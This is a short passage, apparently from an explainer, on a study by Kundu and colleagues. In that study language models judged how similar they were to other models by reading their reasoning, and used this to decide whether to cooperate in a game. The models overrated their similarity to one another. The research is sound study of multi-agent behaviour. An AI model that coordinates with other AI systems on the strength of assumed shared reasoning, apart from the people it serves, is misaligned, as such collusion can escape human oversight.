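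Kundu and colleagues also let models judge how similar they were by reading each other's answers and reasoning. This produced cooperation more consistently than scores from a fixed formula, but the models systematically rated each other as highly similar. If those ratings are too high, a model may cooperate with players whose choices don't depend on the same reasoning and who will defect for the extra payoff.
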